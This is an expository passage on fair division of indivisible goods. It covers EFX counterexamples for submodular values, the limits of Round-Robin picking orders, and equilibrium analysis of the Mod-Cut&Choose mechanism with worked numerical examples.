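The top row also creates no new EFX allocation. Suppose Ann holds B, C and x. After one item is removed from her bundle, Ben could still see B and x there, and Cleo could still see C and x, so each needs a bundle worth at least 4. Without x, Ben needs either B and y or A and C, and Cleo needs either C and y or A and B. If Ben took B and y, Cleo could have neither of her pairs. So Ben has A and C, Cleo has A and B, and only y is left. Whoever gets y, either Ben sees B and y in another agent's bundle or Cleo sees C and y in one. The agent who sees the pair values it at 6 and their own bundle at 5, and the pair remains after one item is removed, so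 the allocation is not EFX.

These values are not submodular, since A and y are worth 1 each to Ann but 6 together. However, EFX depends only on how each agent ranks the bundles, so we can change the values and keep the rankings. We first add a tiny amount for each good, so that a bundle always ranks above any smaller bundle it contains. We then rank the bundles from worst to best, with the empty bundle at position 0, and give a bundle at position $k$ the value $1-2^{-k}$.

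Each step up the ranking now closes half of the remaining distance to 1. If a bundle $T$ contains $S$ and at least one more good, the value of $T$ is at most half as far from 1 as the value of $S$. Adding a good to $S$ gains at least half of $S$'s distance, while adding it to $T$ gains less than $T$'s whole distance. The good therefore adds less to the larger bundle, so the new values are submodular. Akrami and colleagues use a similar conversion. It does not help with additive values. Three agents with additive values always have an EFX allocation, and these rankings allow none, so no additive values can produce them for all three agents.

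In a related example with submodular values, they showed that no allocation is better than 0.958-EFX. For subadditive values the limit falls to 0.891, and without any such condition no fixed fraction can be guaranteed.

### How a computer found the example

The first counterexample to the existence of EFX allocations came from a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. For three agents and a given number of goods, the researchers wrote a formula that has a solution exactly when no EFX allocation exists for some choice of the agents' values. With seven goods, the solver proved that the formula has no solution, so an EFX allocation always exists. Cases in that proof led to a counterexample with eight goods.

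That example was hard for people to check because it consisted of three large tables ranking all 256 possible bundles, according to *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026). In May 2026, Mackenzie and Suzuki published a version that a reader can check by hand, in which the agents' valuations are the same except for the names of the goods. They later wrote *EFX Need Not Exist* with the researchers who had found the first example. The simpler example in that paper, described above, came out of long exchanges with the language models GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, which wrote formulas for another solver. The paper also proves the result for seven goods by hand.

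With $n \geq 3$ agents whose values are submodular and at least $n+5$ goods, no mechanism can guarantee an EFX equilibrium. Any positive result must be for additive values or very small problems.

### Why taking turns is not enough

Round-Robin does not guarantee EFX in equilibrium, even for two additive agents. If both agents value three goods at 10, 2 and 1, their honest reports form the bluff profile, which is an equilibrium, but the resulting allocation violates EFX.

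A better picking order helps only when there are few goods. *First In, Last Out* (Anholcer, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) studies honest agents who value their least favourite good at 1, the next at 2, and so on up to $m$. For $n \geq 5$ such agents, the longest picking order that guarantees EFX covers only $2n$ goods and consists of the first two rounds of balanced alternation.

In longer drafts with $T$ rounds of Round-Robin, one must remove about $\sqrt{2(n-1)T/n}$ goods from a bundle to be sure of ending all envy, whichever goods one removes. For the ten siblings with 1,400 items, that is about 16. Balanced alternation needs about 15, so changing the picking order barely helps.

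Even with two additive agents, no truthful mechanism guarantees EFX for four or more goods, except when values are restricted. The remaining option is a mechanism in which agents may lie but every equilibrium allocation is EFX.

### Cutting and choosing

EFX can be achieved with two strategic agents, using a version of "I cut, you choose". Benjamin Plaut and Tim Roughgarden designed it as an algorithm for honest agents. Amanatidis and colleagues studied it in 2021 as a mechanism for strategic ones, under the name *Mod-Cut&Choose*.

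1. Ann and Ben each report a value for every good.
2. The mechanism goes through the goods from Ann's highest reported value to her lowest. It puts each good into whichever of two bundles is worth less so far by her report, and into the first bundle if they are level.
3. Ben gets the bundle worth more by his report, and Ann gets the other.

If both are honest, the result is EFX. Ben has the bundle he prefers, so he envies nobody. If Ann envies Ben, removing the last good added to his bundle ends her envy, because before that good was added, she valued the bundle no more than the other one. She values no other good in his bundle less, so removing any of them would also end her envy.

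But an honest cutter can get less than her maximin share. Suppose both agents value the piano and the painting at 3 each, and the lamp, the mirror and the clock at 2 each. Her maximin share is 6, because the first two goods are worth 6 together, and so are the other three.

| Good | Honest value | Goes into | First bundle | Second bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| piano | 3 | first | 3 | 0 |
| painting | 3 | second | 3 | 3 |
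| lamp | 2 | first | 5 | 3 |
| mirror | 2 | second | 5 | 5 |
| clock | 2 | first | 7 | 5 |

Ben takes the bundle worth 7, which leaves Ann with 5, only 5/6 of her maximin share.

Ann can do better by reporting 10 for the piano, 4 each for the lamp, the mirror and the clock, and 2 for the painting. The piano goes into the first bundle. The three goods reported at 4 go into the second, because its total stays below 10 until the last of them is added. The second bundle now totals 12, so the painting goes in with the piano. Ann gets 6 whichever bundle Ben takes.

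Ann can use the same trick to produce any split in which both bundles have at least two goods. She reports a high value for one good in the first bundle, values for the goods in the second bundle that add up to slightly more, and very small values for the rest of the first bundle. To get a split in which one bundle has a single good, she reports equal values for all the other goods and their total for the single good. To get a split in which one bundle is empty, she reports 0 for every good.

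### Why every equilibrium is EFX

An equilibrium always exists. Ben's report affects only which of the two bundles he gets, so reporting honestly is always a best response for him. There are only finitely many allocations, so Ann has a best response to his honest report. These two reports form an equilibrium.

In every equilibrium, both agents get at least their maximin shares, because an agent with less could gain by switching strategies. Ann could force the split that defines her maximin share, and then either bundle would be worth at least that much to her. Ben could report honestly and get at least half of his total value, which is never less than his maximin share.

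With two agents, giving each at least their maximin share is enough for EFX. Suppose Ann would still envy Ben after we removed from his bundle a good $g$ that has some value to her. Moving $g$ into her bundle would then produce two bundles that are both worth more to her than her current one. Her maximin share would be larger than the value of her bundle, which we have just ruled out. The same argument applies to Ben.

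This argument covers only the lenient version of EFX. Suppose the goods are a painting worth 1 to each agent and a worthless chair, and Ann reports 0 for both. If Ben is honest, he gets both goods. Ann cannot gain by reporting differently, because Ben takes the painting however she divides the goods. The outcome is therefore an equilibrium, but it fails the strict version of EFX.

As under Round-Robin, each agent's guarantee needs only that agent's own best response.

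### What the cutter and the chooser can gain

The maximin shares are only a lower bound, and different equilibria can favour different agents. Suppose Ann and Ben divide the estate without Cleo. Ann values the car at 15, the clock at 6, the desk at 3, and the lamp and the mirror at 2 each. Ben values the car and the clock at 7 each, and the other items at 5 each.

| Reports | Ann gets | Ben gets | Equilibrium? |
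|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | car (15) | clock, desk, lamp, mirror (22) | no |
| Ben is honest, Ann plays a best response | car, clock (21) | desk, lamp, mirror (15) | yes |
| Ann is honest, Ben reports 14 for the car | car (15) | clock, desk, lamp, mirror (22) | yes |

In the second row, Ann puts the car and the clock together because she knows Ben values them at 14, slightly less than the desk, the lamp and the mirror at 15. He leaves the car and the clock to her.

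In the third row, Ben's exaggeration does not change his own bundle, but it keeps Ann from making that cut. If she put the car with any other good, he would take that bundle, leaving her with less than 15. The bluff profile in Round-Robin deters deviations in a similar way. Ben's exaggeration works only if Ann knows what he has reported. If she expected him to be honest and put the car and the clock together, he would take both, leaving her with 7.

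Against an honest Ben, Ann's best response is also Pareto optimal if no two bundles are worth the same to either agent. Any allocation that was better for one of them and worse for neither would give Ben more than half of his total value. Ann could then have done better by cutting the goods that way, because Ben would have chosen his part. This does not extend to larger groups. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) shows that for any fraction above 2/3, there are four additive agents and nine goods for which no Pareto optimal allocation reaches that fraction of EFX. These agents do have EFX allocations, because there are only nine goods, but none is Pareto optimal.

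Finding Ann's best response is NP-hard. If Ben has the same values as Ann, her best cut is the most even one, and it is hard in general to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. But the problem is hard only when the numbers are very large. If Ben spreads 1,000 points over 30 goods, a program can go through the goods one by one and record, for each total up to 500, the most Ann could get from goods that Ben values at that total. That takes about 15,000 steps. Ann needs to know Ben's points to do this, whereas a best response in two-agent Round-Robin requires only his ranking.

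### Every two-agent mechanism with EFX equilibria

EFX by itself guarantees two agents only 2/3 of their maximin shares. Amanatidis and colleagues showed that equilibria guarantee more under any two-agent mechanism that allocates all the goods, always has an equilibrium, and has only EFX equilibria. Every equilibrium gives both agents their full maximin shares when there are four goods, and more than 2/3 of them for any number of goods.

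To see how the proof works, suppose Ann values the piano and the painting at 2 each, and the lamp and the mirror at 1 each. Her maximin share is 3. If she gets the lamp and the mirror, worth 2 to her, and Ben gets the other two goods, the allocation is EFX, because removing either of Ben's goods leaves a bundle she values at 2.

Suppose some mechanism of this kind has an equilibrium with this outcome, and let $b$ be Ben's report in that equilibrium. Ann is playing a best response, so no report gets her a value above 2 against $b$. Therefore, whatever she reports, she gets either at most one good or just the lamp and the mirror, and Ben gets either at least three goods or the piano and the painting.

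Suppose the same mechanism divides these goods between two other agents, who both value the piano at 1.2, the painting and the lamp at 1 each, and the mirror at 0.1. In the only EFX division, one gets the piano and the mirror, worth 1.3, and the other gets the painting and the lamp, worth 2. The mechanism must have an equilibrium that produces this division, so the agent in Ben's position gets at most 2. But if he submits $b$, he gets either three goods, worth at least 2.1, or the piano and the painting, worth 2.2. He would gain by changing his report, so no such equilibrium exists. The mechanism therefore cannot have given Ann only 2.

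The proof for more goods starts from the same kind of allocation. Suppose Ann has exactly 2/3 of her maximin share. Ben's bundle is then worth at least 4/3 of that share to her. If it contained three or more goods that she values, removing the least valuable would leave at least 8/9 of her share, which is more than she has, so the allocation would not be EFX. He must therefore hold exactly two goods that she values, each worth as much to her as her whole bundle. The same contradiction then follows, with the extra goods worth almost nothing to the two other agents.

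This rules out exactly 2/3 but does not establish a fixed larger fraction, so equilibria of some mechanism might come arbitrarily close to 2/3. Amanatidis and colleagues suspect that full maximin shares are not guaranteed in general with five or more goods, but Mod-Cut&Choose guarantees them for any number because Ann can force any split.

### How far the result reaches

The two-agent result also holds for non-additive values if Ann cuts and Ben then chooses in person. He takes the bundle he prefers, so he envies nobody. If Ann's bundle failed EFX, she could have moved one good from his bundle into hers before he chose. As long as she values every extra good at least a little, she would prefer either new bundle to the one she has, so her cut was not a best response. But finding a cut that satisfies EFX may be hard. Alkassar and colleagues cite a proof that, for two agents with submodular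 values, computing an EFX allocation is as hard as a whole class of problems with no known fast method.

With three agents, both halves of the argument fail. An agent who gets her full maximin share may no longer have even a fixed fraction of EF1, and for some values no allocation gives everyone their maximin shares. Cut-and-choose can also fail. Suppose Ann cuts the goods into three bundles and would accept two of them under EFX, but Ben and Cleo would each accept only the third. No assignment satisfies all three, so someone has to cut the goods again.

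The proofs that an EFX allocation exists for three additive agents resolve such conflicts by moving goods and trying again. The agents' reports determine which goods move, so a lie can change the bundles as well as who gets them. In 2021, Amanatidis and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the procedure of Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn has any pure Nash equilibria, and they doubted that one could analyse the best existing methods when agents are strategic.

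A proof that Alkassar and colleagues published on 30 November 2026 suggests a partial answer. Call a bundle *feasible* for Ann if Ben and Cleo can divide the remaining goods so that neither has an EFX complaint against anyone. The proof gives Ann the feasible bundle she values most. It then shows that Ben and Cleo can divide the rest so that removing any one good from either of their bundles leaves a bundle that is feasible for Ann. She values none of these smaller bundles more than her own, so she has no EFX complaint either.

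If we used this proof as a mechanism, Ann would have no reason to lie, because only Ben's and Cleo's reports determine which bundles are feasible. But Ben and Cleo could still gain by lying, and the proof does not show that their reports would reach an equilibrium, or that such an equilibrium would be EFX under their true values.

For four or more agents with additive valuations, it is not known whether an EFX allocation always exists, even without strategic behavior. Designing a mechanism that always has an equilibrium, and whose equilibria are all EFX, would prove that such an allocation always exists. A single instance with no EFX allocation would show that no such mechanism is possible.
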